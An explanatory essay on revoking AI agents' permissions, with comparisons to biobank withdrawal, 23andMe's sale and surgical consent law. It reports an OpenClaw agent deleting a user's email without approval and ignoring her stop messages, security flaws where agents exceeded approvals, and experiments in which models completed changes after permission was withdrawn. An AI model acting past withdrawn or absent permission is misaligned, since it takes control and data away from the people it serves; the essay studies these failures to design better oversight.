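In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw to archive old email from some of her accounts. She asked it to look at another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her instruction ended with "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces. This had worked well on a small test inbox, but in her real inbox the agent began deleting messages.

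Screenshots from Meta's AI alignment director show her asking OpenClaw at 6:00 pm what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW". It kept running commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote. She ran to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb" and, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, killed the processes there.

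Yue blames compaction for the deletions. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and every email an agent opens uses some of it. When the window fills, the software compacts older material into a shorter summary. Yue's inbox was large enough to trigger this, and she says the agent lost her original instruction in the process. Afterwards the agent saved her rule to a memory file, whose contents survive compaction. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that she called the episode a "rookie mistake", because she had moved from the test inbox to the real one with the same safeguard.

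Compaction could explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it carried on after 6:01. Yue sent her stop messages in plain words while the deletions were under way. OpenClaw had an emergency stop at the time. Commenters told her that the program itself recognises a plain "stop", without relying on the model to interpret it, but she hadn't sent that word on its own.

Within days, OpenClaw released a test version, 2026.2.24, that added "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that" to the phrases that halt the agent, according to its notes (OpenClaw, 2026). Two of Yue's three messages would now stop it. The phrase still has to stand alone, though, so "stop, those are the wrong emails" might not work. People in a hurry are likely to write something like that, because it is how they would talk to a person.

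Accounts of the damage vary. Ahmed quotes the researcher Kate Crawford as saying that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, but a command in the screenshots targets only messages from before 15 February that weren't on a list of ones to keep. Yue had never permitted any deletions, so the agent was already exceeding its permission when she told it to do nothing at all. It kept going, which made the case a failed withdrawal of permission as well.

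### How a withdrawal gets lost

First, a message withdrawing permission may not reach the model in time. According to *Command queue*, part of OpenClaw's documentation, when a message arrives while the agent is working, the program by default lets any running tool finish, then shows the message to the model before its next decision. If the model has requested several actions in parallel, all of them go ahead. Under other settings, or if the current run can't accept new messages, the message waits until the whole run has ended. Waiting was the default around the start of 2026, which may be why Yue's messages had no effect.

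An assistant can reasonably finish what it is doing before it reads most new messages, such as Ana's "and get some milk" when it is halfway through an order. But if she writes "stop" during a job that involves 500 deletions, her message is useless if the program holds it until the job ends. The program therefore has to recognise a withdrawal before the model reads it. OpenClaw has fixed phrases and a separate stop command for this purpose, and users can also choose a setting in which any new message aborts the current run.

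An agent can also act on an approval that has since been withdrawn, because it typically reads the approval, prepares a request and sends it some time later. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) describes an agent that is preparing to release a piece of software when the owner withdraws its only approval. The software, its destination and its specification stay the same, so a check for changes to them passes and the release goes ahead without permission.

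If a Claude Code user clicks "don't ask again" for a command and later tells the agent in conversation to stop running it, the saved rule remains, and the command may still run without a prompt in the next session. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of research on agents that keep information between sessions, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out that a stored credential can grant access long after the user meant it to lapse. An old summary can also override newer evidence because the agent's memory system finds it more easily. If Ana changes her mind in May, her assistant may still retrieve what she said in January.

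Ding and colleagues classified 435 works and found that researchers had focused more on how agents gather and retrieve information than on how they discard it. Their selection doesn't cover all the research or measure what commercial products do. Still, it suggests that developers have had more research to draw on for storing permissions than for ending them.

Delegation creates more copies of the permission. Ana's assistant might ask one sub-agent to compare clinics and another to fill in forms, and both could keep working after she stops the assistant. The Restatement makes a human agent responsible to the principal for the conduct of a subagent it appoints. That gives the principal someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't ensure that the subagent learns the permission has been withdrawn. OpenClaw's documentation describes a technical solution in which accepted work can continue after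 the user disconnects, but each later action still triggers a check of whether the original source has lost its authority, even if a sub-agent performs the action. This can work for permissions that OpenClaw controls, but it can't stop a fitness app from using data it already has or its own token.

In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a workshop of 30 experts in Valencia, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) argue that human oversight requires the power to intervene, enough information to understand what is happening, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. Yue had the authority and could see the commands on her phone, but she couldn't intervene until she reached the computer. Jenkins and colleagues also regard it as an open question who should be able to suspend or revoke an approval when several companies supply parts of one agent.

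### Seventeen flaws that companies have fixed

Santos-Grueiro searched public security advisories for cases in which a product did something its approval did not cover, and found 17 that met criteria he had set beforehand. They involve OpenClaw, Claude Code and the coding tool Cursor, and the makers have fixed all of them.

In 12 of the 17 cases, nothing had changed since the user gave approval, but the product did something the approval didn't cover. In one, OpenClaw treated approval to run a command in one folder as approval to run it in another. These failures concern the scope of a permission and would have happened even if nobody had wanted to withdraw one.

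In the other five, an approval survived a change that should have ended it. For example, OpenClaw would run a script that had been rewritten after the user approved it. Only one closely resembles a withdrawal. In that case, OpenClaw could carry out a queued action after the operator had tightened the policy that allowed it. Santos-Grueiro also mentions an older program for automating software builds, which at one point had rerun a script after somebody revoked its approval.

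The 17 advisories include only flaws that somebody found and reported, and 13 of them concern OpenClaw, so they can't show how common such failures are or which product is safest. The same weakness may exist in other products. Santos-Grueiro examined OpenHands and LangChain, a widely used set of tools for building agents, and found that neither checks the approval again when the approved action runs.

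### What agents do when they know, and when they don't

Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 tasks that involved making a lasting change to a record. The instructions allowed the change only while the approval, and the conditions under which the owner had given it, still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or something else removed the agent's authority.

In some runs the agent received no signal. In others, the result of the agent's preparatory step came with a factual notice of the change. In a third set, the agent had a tool for checking the current status at any time. Each task had two versions with different changes, which makes 36 runs per model in each condition. The table counts the runs in which the agent completed the task without authority.

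| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Checked the status after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |

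Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's service refused some of the requests under its rules on cybersecurity.

Three of the five models, GPT, Fable and Sonnet, went ahead after permission was withdrawn in only one of the 95 runs in which they were due to receive a notice. Being able to check the status of the permission helped much less, because most of the models seldom checked and only GPT did so regularly. GPT checked in 34 of its 36 runs and almost stopped making unauthorised changes. Sonnet checked in 12 of its runs and still made 22 unauthorised changes.

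The notice itself seems to have made the difference. Santos-Grueiro compared pairs of runs in which a model had behaved identically up to the change. Sonnet completed 29 of its 34 matched runs without authority when it received no notice, and none when it received one. Gemma completed all 32 of its matched runs without authority when it received no notice, and 8 when it received one. Qwen, a much smaller model, had 15 unauthorised completions in the notice runs. In 12 of them, it had sent the change together with the preparatory step, before any notice could arrive.

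The table mixes withdrawn approvals with other kinds of change. In 14 of the 36 cases, the agent could have discovered the problem by rereading the record, for instance because somebody had edited it. Without a signal, Gemma still completed 13 of these and GPT completed 8. The other 22 cases were withdrawn approvals or cancelled branches of work, which the agent could not discover without a signal. Any completion in those cases was bound to be unauthorised, so it is evidence of a weakness in the system around the agent and hardly any evidence about the model's willingness to stop. Santos-Grueiro doesn't break down the notice and status-tool results by type of change.

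Two smaller experiments tested only withdrawn approvals. One used three customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark: changing an address, returning an item and cancelling an order. When the owner withdrew permission just before the first change, Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet made the change in all 12 of their runs. The benchmark gave them full marks because it checks only the final state of the database. When a status query showed the withdrawal, these four models did not make the change in any of their 12 runs. Qwen never queried the status, so it was never shown the withdrawal.

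In the other experiment, agents fixed old bugs in a software library and published the result. Their instructions included a command for checking whether they still had approval to publish to the live version, and directions to use a separately approved test version if they didn't. GPT, Fable and Sonnet each had four runs in which the owner withdrew approval without telling the agent and the publishing service didn't check for it. In all 12 runs, the agent published to the live version. In 12 further runs, the service did check and refused the agents. None of these agents had checked their approval before trying to publish. The refusal had much the same effect as a notice of withdrawal, as 11 agents then published to the test version as instructed and one stopped.

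The obedience may partly reflect general caution. In a simpler test, Santos-Grueiro showed each model a record, sometimes with an explicit flag that it was no longer valid, and asked it to commit or abort. GPT went ahead with only 4 of the 215 flagged records, but it also aborted all 54 harmless ones. Qwen went ahead with 207 of the 215, so an explicit flag doesn't reliably stop every model.

These results make it plausible that Yue's agent kept going because her messages reached it too late. A capable model that had read "Do not do that" before its next command would probably have stopped. However, her agent may have run on a model unlike those tested, and responding to a clear notice in a test is easier than managing an inbox after the original instruction has disappeared.

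### Checking the permission at the commit point

However often an agent checks its permission, the principal may withdraw it a moment after the last check. Santos-Grueiro therefore proposes moving the final check to the service that makes the change, such as the email provider that deletes the message. He calls this commit-time authorization. In simplified notation, the service may carry out an act *c* only if

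there is a justification *J* such that live(*J*, *c*) ∧ current(*J*) ∧ ready(*J*) ∧ bound(*J*, *c*) ∧ eligible(*J*)

Before an AI agent acts, its approval must still be in force and cover the act. The facts the approval depends on must be current, and any earlier steps it requires must be complete. The request must match the act the owner approved, including its target and contents. The branch of work that the act belongs to must not have been cancelled. All five conditions must hold for the same justification.

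Suppose an agent has approval to change the status of a support ticket, which is at version 7. While the agent prepares its request, the owner withdraws the approval. The ticket is still at version 7, so a service that checks only the version makes the change. A service that uses commit-time authorization finds no current approval and refuses. If a second person has separately approved the same change, the service can make it under that approval.

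A variation shows why a single approval must meet every condition. Somebody edits the ticket, creating version 8. The owner gives approval 4 for version 8 and then withdraws it, but approval 3, given for version 7, is still live. A service that checks the conditions separately could find that approval 3 is live and that approval 4 matches the current version. Both conditions would seem to hold, even though nobody currently approves a change to version 8.

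The service also has to check the approval and make the change in one indivisible step. In one set of tests, one service held the approval and another held the ticket. The agent's software rechecked the approval just before sending its request, which caught approvals that had already ended but missed those the owner withdrew between the recheck and the change.

The check is fast. Santos-Grueiro's version typically took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer to decide than a simpler program that enforced the same policy. The whole protected sequence, from the request to the completed change, took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, or roughly a twentieth of a second. That delay wouldn't matter to somebody whose assistant is ordering vegetables.

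A standing permission, such as an "always allow" rule, can work under this scheme if the approval service has a record of the rule's scope and can tell from it whether each act is covered. A rule that lets the assistant spend up to $80 a week at a named grocer would pass easily. "Keep me healthy" is too vague for the service to tell whether it covers an email to Ana's doctor, so somebody would first have to turn it into narrower rules. Ending the whole permission would be much easier, because the service could refuse everything once no live approval remained.

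Commit-time authorization also needs the cooperation of the companies whose services the agent uses. Yue's instruction to ask her first existed only in her conversation with the agent, so an email service that received a valid token and a deletion request could not have detected it. The scheme would have protected her only if the service had required a live approval for each deletion and had obtained it from somewhere the agent couldn't alter.

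When one service holds the approval and another makes the change, an action can still go ahead for a short time after approval is withdrawn. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the first service issues a reservation, which permits one exact act, works once and soon expires. If the owner withdraws approval after that, the reservation stays usable until it expires. Making reservations expire sooner shortens this period but can prevent legitimate work. With a limit of 100 milliseconds, almost no requests finished on a desktop computer handling sixteen at once, because the typical delay before a reservation could be used was 342 milliseconds. At the same limit, over 95% finished when the work was spread across separate processes on cloud machines, provided that the requests concerned different records.

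Strict checks can also block actions people still want. In one test, each model submitted two approved changes to the same ticket. The first change created a new version of the ticket, which invalidated the approval for the second, so the service refused the second change. Such a refusal is tolerable for a bank transfer but would be irritating for a shopping list. The check also can't account for facts the policy's author forgot to include, stop acts that bypass the protected service, or take back information the agent has already disclosed.

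### Permissions that end by themselves

All of these methods depend on somebody deciding to withdraw the permission, but Ana may forget that it exists. An expiry date covers that case, and it still works if a message gets stuck in a queue or the agent loses an instruction during compaction. The law already allows for expiry dates, since an agent's authority ends when the agent and the principal have agreed it will.

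The expiry date has to be set in a system that can block the action. If Ana tells her assistant "only until Easter" in conversation, those words could disappear from its context, as Yue's did. A token that expires is better, but only if the software can't keep renewing it without her. Otherwise, refresh tokens could extend a one-hour permission indefinitely.

How soon a permission should expire depends on how often Ana wants to be asked to renew it. A one-day permission would limit what the assistant can do after she has forgotten about it, but she would have to renew it 365 times a year, which would probably cause approval fatigue. Monthly renewal needs only about twelve decisions a year, few enough for her to look at what the assistant has been doing before she agrees. If she does nothing, the assistant stops when the permission expires, whereas an open-ended permission would let it continue.

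Expiry can also cause harm. If the assistant orders Ana's monthly medicine and its permission expires while she is travelling, she could run out. The assistant should warn her well before the permission expires, and it may need a way to finish a task that would be dangerous to leave half done.

### Withdrawing part of a permission

People often want to change one instruction and keep the rest. Ana might tell her assistant to stop using her sleep data but carry on with the groceries. If the system cancels the whole permission, she has to approve everything again, but if it changes too little, it may go ahead with plans it made using that data.

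*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that records what the user has authorised, what trusted sources report, the conclusions that follow from both, and which items depend on which. When the user revises or revokes something, the system invalidates only the items that depend on it.

In their example, a user is booking flights for passengers A and B and changes B's travel date. The system discards the flight it had chosen for B but keeps everything about A. If the user had set a limit of $100 and B's new flight costs $120, the system shows the new price and the $20 excess, and asks for a higher limit for B alone.

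A consequence can be new even if it follows from what the user has already accepted. Wang and colleagues describe a customer who pays a $348 fare with a nonrefundable $500 certificate, which wastes $152. The customer may have agreed to the flight and to using the certificate without noticing the loss, so the system asks for separate approval. It doesn't ask again about consequences that add nothing new or stay within a limit the user has set. If a business rule forbids the action, the system blocks it even if the user approves.

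Wang and colleagues tested the system with three models on airline and retail tasks, and reported that it made the agents' actions safer and helped them complete more tasks. These tasks suit the system well because dates, prices and passengers are easy to record separately, and developers can write rules about how they fit together. The system also relies on users to say explicitly when they are withdrawing permission.

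Ana's sleep data would be harder to separate. A pending referral to a sleep clinic obviously depends on it, so the referral should lapse when she withdraws the data. But the assistant may also have started ordering less coffee because she slept badly. If nobody recorded that reason, the smaller coffee order will look like an ordinary grocery choice, and the assistant will keep acting on information she has told it not to use.

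## What can withdrawal undo after an AI system has acted?

Suppose Ana withdraws her whole permission after six months, and this time the withdrawal works. The assistant reads her message, its tokens expire and it starts nothing new. The dinner it cancelled in the first month still didn't happen, and the insurer still has her sleep data. Ending the permission doesn't reverse the assistant's past acts, and Ana usually can't reverse them without other people's help.

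### What remains

Some acts are easy to reverse, such as placing an order that the grocer hasn't yet packed. Others need a second act to make up for the first, like an apology to a friend, and some are permanent. Even cancelling an act may not undo all its effects. Jenkins and colleagues describe an agent that tries to book a restaurant and gives it the user's address. The booking fails and the agent goes elsewhere, but the first restaurant still has the address.

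Copies of data are harder to delete than the original. If Ana's assistant sent her sleep record to a fitness app and the app passed it to an advertiser, she has to find both companies and persuade them to delete it, and she may not know that the advertiser exists.

People and programs also draw conclusions from data, and those conclusions can remain after the data is deleted. An insurer that has used Ana's sleep record to calculate a risk score can delete the record and keep the score. Her own assistant draws conclusions too. Jenkins and colleagues give another example, in which an agent suggests a run, the user declines, and the agent learns something about the user's physical condition. They add that an agent's memory of what it learns this way becomes mixed with the information it uses to do its work, which makes it hard to delete one without damaging the other.

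Other people will have relied on what the assistant did. A clinic has held an appointment for Ana, and a friend whose invitation the assistant declined for her has made other plans. Reversing the assistant's actions could be unfair to people who did nothing wrong.

Finally, Ana has come to rely on the arrangement. After six months she may not remember when her prescription runs out or which bills she used to pay by hand. Jenkins and colleagues warn that people who depend on an agent tell it more and rely on it more, and that the change can be too gradual to notice. Ana would still be free to withdraw, but it would be harder than in the first week, and it could be even harder with a far more capable system.

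### How biobanks narrowed the right to withdraw

Biobanks have dealt with this problem for longer than AI companies have. *The evolution of withdrawal* (Melham, Briceno Moraia and colleagues, 2014) traces a research participant's right to leave back to the Nuremberg Code, which followed the trials of Nazi doctors. Under the Code, participants could end an experiment if they reached a physical or mental state in which continuing seemed impossible. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's principles for medical research, greatly widened the right by letting participants leave at any time, without reprisal. In 2003, a UNESCO declaration on human genetic data also gave people who withdrew a say over what happened to their samples and data.

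Melham and colleagues suggest that this may have been the high point. In 2009 an international council of medical science organisations issued guidelines for epidemiology, the study of disease in populations. The guidelines require researchers to stop collecting new data about anyone who withdraws, but allow them to keep the data they already hold if they warned participants of this at the start.

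The effect of withdrawing from medical research depends on the kind of research. Someone who leaves a drug trial stops taking the drug, so the withdrawal takes effect at once. But by the time a biobank donor withdraws, laboratories the donor has never dealt with may have copied the data and merged it into totals from which no individual's data can be separated. Melham and colleagues conclude that withdrawing from a biobank can only prevent future uses of material the bank already has.

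UK Biobank, which holds samples and health information from a large group of volunteers, offered three levels of withdrawal when they examined its policy:

| Level | May the bank contact the participant? | May it collect new information from medical records? | May researchers use the existing samples and data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further contact | No | Yes | Yes |
| No further access | No | No | Yes |
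| No further use | No | No | Not in new research, and the bank destroys the samples |

Even the third level has limits. UK Biobank warns that it may not be able to trace every leftover sample it has sent out, that it keeps some information for audits, and that it can't remove anyone's data from a finished analysis. The Swedish biobank LifeGene keeps a small record of each person who leaves, partly so that it doesn't contact them again.

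AWI-Gen, a study of heart disease, diabetes and related conditions in four African countries, has a stricter cut-off, because participants can't have their data removed once the study has sent it to an international archive. *Genomic and environmental risk factors for cardiometabolic diseases in Africa* (Ali, Soo and colleagues, 2018) describes a careful consent process for the first phase, which recruited more than 11,000 people. Staff translated the documents into local languages and read them aloud to people who couldn't read, with a witness present. Each participant received a random code, and the key linking codes to names stayed in a locked cabinet at the local centre.

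That arrangement protects privacy, but an archive holding only coded records can't tell which record belongs to a participant who writes to it. The transfer to the archive therefore works as a commit point for the data. A participant who wants to keep the option of leaving would need to know the transfer date, which probably matters more to them than the date on the consent form.

People can disagree about whether a right this limited is still a right to withdraw. Its defenders can argue that withdrawal never reversed the past, since a volunteer who left a drug trial had still taken the earlier doses. Removing people from published results would also falsify the record of what researchers had found, which other scientists need to check the work. On this view, donors lose nothing they were promised, as long as the bank explained the limits before they agreed.

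Critics can reply that the volunteer at least stopped taking the drug. HUNT Biosciences, a Norwegian biobank, deletes a departing participant's data and destroys the samples, but projects already under way keep their own copies with the names removed. If one of those projects runs a new analysis next year, that is a future use the participant can't prevent. HUNT says its research partners need to be able to rely on finishing their projects. That may be a good reason, but it concerns the partners' convenience, while removing one person from a published average is impossible.

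The critics seem right about ongoing projects, and the defenders about finished ones. A donor who can stop every use that is still stoppable has a real right to withdraw, even if much of what has already been done can't be undone. Each use that a bank could stop but continues weakens that right. Warning donors on the consent form makes continued use fairer, but it doesn't strengthen the right.

Melham and colleagues want biobanks to offer more levels of withdrawal and, eventually, a way to return. Someone who is ill or busy could then take a break from questionnaires without leaving for good. An AI assistant could offer similar levels. Ana might want it to stop acting but keep its notes, or stop collecting health data but continue ordering food.

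### The sale of 23andMe

In March 2025 the genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy. Its most valuable asset was DNA data from at least 13 million people who had mailed in saliva samples, usually to learn about their ancestry or risk of disease. Customers therefore had to consider what they had agreed to and what they could take back.

Everyone who used 23andMe accepted its terms and privacy statement. Research required a separate consent, which an outside ethics board reviewed. *Statement of Joseph Selsavage* (Selsavage, 2025), the interim chief executive's testimony to the US Senate, reports that over 80% of customers gave it. 23andMe's *Research Participation and Consent* told customers that the research topics ranged from disease to human migration, which is more than the Havasupai donors were told about migration research.

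The sale depended on the privacy statement, which 23andMe had updated 22 times since 2007. The statement didn't explicitly mention a transfer of data in bankruptcy until June 2022. The Record's *23andMe privacy ombudsman recommends company obtains consent for sale of customer data* reports that millions of customers hadn't logged in since that change. Neil Richards, the court-appointed privacy ombudsman, thought it very unlikely that a typical customer had understood that such a sale was possible. He recommended asking each customer for separate consent.

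Loeb & Loeb's *23andMe Bankruptcy* (2025), a law firm's commentary, calls the ombudsman's report "a conclusion searching for supporting facts". It argues that customers would probably have had no complaint under the privacy statement if another company had acquired all of 23andMe in an ordinary merger a year earlier, and that a buyer who keeps the old promises leaves them in much the same position. This is a reasonable point about the sale, but it doesn't address the concern about how customers had agreed, because someone who last logged in before 2022 can hardly have accepted wording that the company added later.

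The drug company Regeneron first won the auction for 23andMe with a bid of $256 million, and more than two dozen states sued to stop the deal. TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit set up by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, then won a second round with $305 million. In *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe*, Ruwitch (2025) reports that the judge saw the sale to TTAM as a sale of customer data "only in a technical sense". One of the states' lawyers said that the management, privacy policies and security would stay the same. Five states still objected, but the sale closed that July.

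California kept appealing after two courts rejected its objection to the sale of 23andMe. The state's genetic privacy law requires a company to get a customer's explicit consent before transferring their genetic data. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures $6 Million Settlement in 23andMe Litigation* (2026) announces a deal, subject to court approval, that ends the appeal and the state's claims over a data breach. Customers can still have their data deleted, but the settlement would leave no appeal ruling on whether the company should have asked for their consent before the sale.

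Selsavage told a House hearing that about 1.9 million people, roughly 15% of customers, had requested deletion between the bankruptcy filing and 10 June 2025. He called the process very easy, but customers who wrote to the ombudsman described difficulties, including with the accounts of relatives who had died.

In the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Securing Americans' Genetic Information* (2025), Selsavage said that deletion erased all of a customer's digital data except their name, email address and purchase information, and that 23andMe destroyed any stored saliva. That answer omitted the test results held by the company's lab. In a 2024 statement quoted in Android Police's *Federal law could prevent your 23andMe data deletion*, the company had said that laboratory rules required its lab to keep those results with the customer's identity removed. The minimum period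 is two years under federal rules and three in some places, including California.

Deletion didn't undo past research either. 23andMe had published 293 papers and had worked with the drug company GSK since 2018. When a congressman asked whether opting out removed a customer's data from GSK, Wojcicki answered that it removed the data from future analyses. She said GSK had received summaries, such as a link between a gene and Parkinson's disease, and never individual records. If so, a customer had little to recover from GSK, because nobody could trace an individual through a finding about thousands of people. The current European version of 23andMe's *Research Consent Document* says that a withdrawal applies to research that begins more than 30 days after the request.

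The 2023 theft of 23andMe customers' data was more serious. Hackers entered about 14,000 accounts using passwords stolen from other websites, then used a feature for finding relatives to reach the profiles of nearly seven million people. Some of the data appeared for sale, including lists of customers with Jewish or Chinese ancestry. Asking 23andMe to delete the data does not remove the copies that buyers hold. The only remaining remedy is compensation, and 23andMe is bankrupt and has little to pay. Georgia Attorney General's *Carr Announces Multistate Settlement with 23andMe Over Genetic Data Breach* puts the states' allowed claims at $150 million and the amount they will recover at $18 million.

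When customers delete their accounts, their relatives' data may also remain in the genetic database. A sister, for example, shares about half of a customer's DNA. She has her own right to stay, so it is hard to see how the customer's withdrawal could ever cover the DNA they share.

### Can a trained model forget?

A statistical link between a gene and a disease reveals almost nothing about any one customer, but a trained AI model can hold more. During training, a program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions of the training data. A language model may memorise a passage word for word, but the passage isn't stored in one place where somebody could find and delete it.

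Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a model after training. Let *D* be all the training data, *F* the part to forget and *A* the training procedure. The original model is *A*(*D*), and the ideal result is

*A*(*D* \ *F*)

This is the model that training would have produced without *F*. Retraining from scratch without that data is certain to produce it, but training a large model is far too expensive to repeat every time someone withdraws. Some researchers reduce the cost by dividing the data among several smaller models, so that a withdrawal requires retraining only one. Most work on large language models instead starts from *A*(*D*) and adjusts the weights until the model behaves as though it had never been trained on *F*.

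A model that behaves as if it has forgotten something may still retain it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) tested what happens when models that have undergone unlearning have their weights rounded to fewer digits, a common way to make models cheaper to run. When the unlearning method was designed to preserve the model's other abilities, models retained on average 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before rounding and 83% afterwards. These methods change the weights only slightly, so a rounded weight often has the same value it would have had without unlearning.

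A little extra training can have a similar effect. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2025), Hu and colleagues took models that had gone through unlearning and trained them on loosely related public text. After training on general information about the characters in Harry Potter, a model that was supposed to have forgotten the books could again reproduce passages from them. Those passages weren't in the new text, so the model must still have held them.

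*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tested a more thorough method, training a fresh model to imitate one that had gone through unlearning. The fresh model picked up the behaviour but much less of the knowledge that unlearning had hidden. On artificial language and arithmetic tasks, one version resisted relearning about as well as a model trained from scratch on filtered data, and used 60% to 80% as much compute. This is an improvement, but it still takes far too much compute for a single user's request.

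These experiments mostly concern whole subjects or well-known books, and one person's records are a different case. A model may have learned almost nothing from Ana's conversations, which would leave little to remove, but she would have trouble finding that out. If a company tells her its model no longer mentions her, its only evidence is that the model didn't do so in the tests the company ran.

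Regulators have sometimes avoided the technical problem by ordering a company to destroy the model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Everalbum, whose app stored people's photos. The company had promised to delete the photos of users who deactivated their accounts but had kept them, and it had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition. The FTC required it to delete the deactivated users' photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

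The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, took a similar position in December 2024. If a company has unlawfully trained a model on personal data, a regulator may order it to erase the data or, where proportionate, the model itself.

All of this concerns data that a company obtained or kept wrongly. If Ana validly agreed to let the assistant's makers train on her conversations and changes her mind six months later, they have done neither. She can expect them to leave her conversations out of the next model's training data, but she would have a much weaker case for making them destroy the current model.

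### What the law does about past acts

Under Article 7(3) of the EU's GDPR, people can withdraw consent to the use of their personal data at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting was. But withdrawal doesn't make earlier use unlawful, and the company must tell people this before they consent.

Article 17 separately allows a person who withdraws consent to have the data erased if the company has no other legal ground for using it. There are exceptions, including one for scientific research that erasure would seriously impair. Article 19 requires the company to tell everyone it gave the data to about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. So a European user of Ana's assistant could ask its makers to track down the copies, although a company that no longer knows where they are can say that it did what was feasible.

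Purchases and contracts depend on other rules. If Ana hasn't told her regular grocer about the withdrawal, the assistant may still have apparent authority to order there because of past dealings. A shop that had never dealt with her would have much less to rely on. To end the apparent authority, she needs to tell the businesses the assistant used, which requires a list of them.

It is less clear how these rules apply to software. The American Law Institute's Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, and its rules on agents cover people and organisations. This could leave Ana worse off than if she had used a human assistant. She can disown a human assistant's unauthorised purchase, at least if the shop had no reason to think she had authorised it. If the assistant is a program, a court might treat the purchase as her own.

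A principal can also make an unauthorised act binding by approving it afterwards. The law calls this ratification, and it treats the act as if the agent had had authority all along. Conduct can count as approval. Suppose the assistant buys a $600 treadmill that Ana's permission didn't cover. If she finds out and runs on it every morning for a month, she has probably ratified the purchase.

She isn't bound if she didn't know the important facts, for example that the treadmill came with a two-year subscription. She also can't accept only part of the contract, for example by keeping the treadmill but refusing to pay for its delivery. Someone who reviews six months of an assistant's work therefore has reason to object quickly to whatever they don't accept, because continuing to use a purchase may bind them to it even after they withdraw the permission.

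### What Ana can get back

If Ana withdraws after six months, her position is roughly as follows.

| What the assistant did or holds | What she can recover | What she can't |
|---|---|---|
| Bought food and other goods | Refunds on whatever the shops take back | The money for food she has eaten |
| Cancelled dinners and declined invitations | New plans, if she contacts her friends | The evenings, and any invitations she never received because friends had stopped asking |
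| Emailed a test result to her doctor | A correction, if the email was wrong or misleading | The doctor's knowledge of it, and probably the entry in her medical record |
| Sent sleep data to an insurer and a fitness app | Deletion of their copies, where the law or their terms provide for it | Copies they have passed on that nobody can trace, and decisions the insurer has already made |
| Kept notes about her | The saved notes and conversation history | Habits based on them that nobody recorded, such as the smaller coffee order |
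| Supplied conversations for training a model | Exclusion from later training, if the company offers it | Certainty that the existing model has forgotten her |
| Dealt with shops in her name | Freedom from new orders once she has told them | Payment for orders they filled in good faith |
| Took over her routines | The routines, with some effort | The months in which she was out of practice |

23andMe's *Requesting account closure* advises customers to download their information before they confirm the deletion, because they then lose access immediately and can't cancel. Ana has even more reason to download her assistant's history first, since it is probably her only complete record of which friends the assistant turned down, which companies have her data and when her next prescription is due.

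## Can earlier consent justify an intervention the person did not foresee or now resists?

Ana can withdraw her permission because she is awake, understands what her assistant is doing and can object to it. Doctors often treat people who can't withdraw permission this way. A surgeon may find something unexpected while a patient is unconscious, and a patient with dementia may push away a nurse who is doing what she once asked for in writing. In either case, the doctor has to decide how much the patient's earlier consent justifies.

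### The unconscious patient

In 1905 the Minnesota Supreme Court considered the case of a woman who had agreed to an operation on her right ear, but whose surgeon operated on her left. According to Justice Brown's opinion in *Mohr v. Williams*, the surgeon had found a polyp and probably some diseased bone in the right ear, but couldn't fully examine the left because something was blocking it. When he looked again with her under anaesthetic, he found that the left ear was worse than the right, and the right was better than he had expected, so he operated on the left. The operation was skilful, but she said it had greatly damaged her hearing, and she sued him for assault and battery.

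Brown compared her agreement to a contract that let the surgeon operate "to the extent of the consent given, but no further". Doctors could still treat an unconscious accident victim who needed urgent care, and a surgeon could extend an operation to remove an unexpected danger to the patient's life or health. But this surgeon found the disease by examining the other ear separately, not while operating on the right one, and the patient had never had trouble with that other ear. Her family doctor was in the room and didn't object, but she had asked him there to calm her nerves, not to make decisions for her. The court left a jury to decide whether she had consented or the ear's condition was an emergency. If neither was true, the operation was a battery, even if it had gone well.

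Fifty years later, the North Carolina Supreme Court sided with a surgeon. In *Phoebe G. Kennedy v. Dr. Fountain Parrott* (1956), a woman had agreed to have her appendix out. During the operation, the surgeon saw enlarged cysts on her left ovary and punctured them. She later developed phlebitis (vein inflammation) in her leg and argued that he had punctured the cysts without her permission. The court held that consent to major internal surgery is general unless there is evidence to the contrary. A surgeon may therefore treat any diseased condition in the area of the incision if good surgery requires it, the patient can't consent at the time, and no one authorized to consent for her is immediately available.

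The court reasoned that the older rule, which required consent for every extension of an operation, came from a time when patients were usually awake and the surgeon could ask them. By the 1950s, surgeons often couldn't complete a diagnosis until the patient was under anaesthesia. The court therefore treated the surgeon as the patient's representative, since she had chosen him and presumably trusted his judgement.

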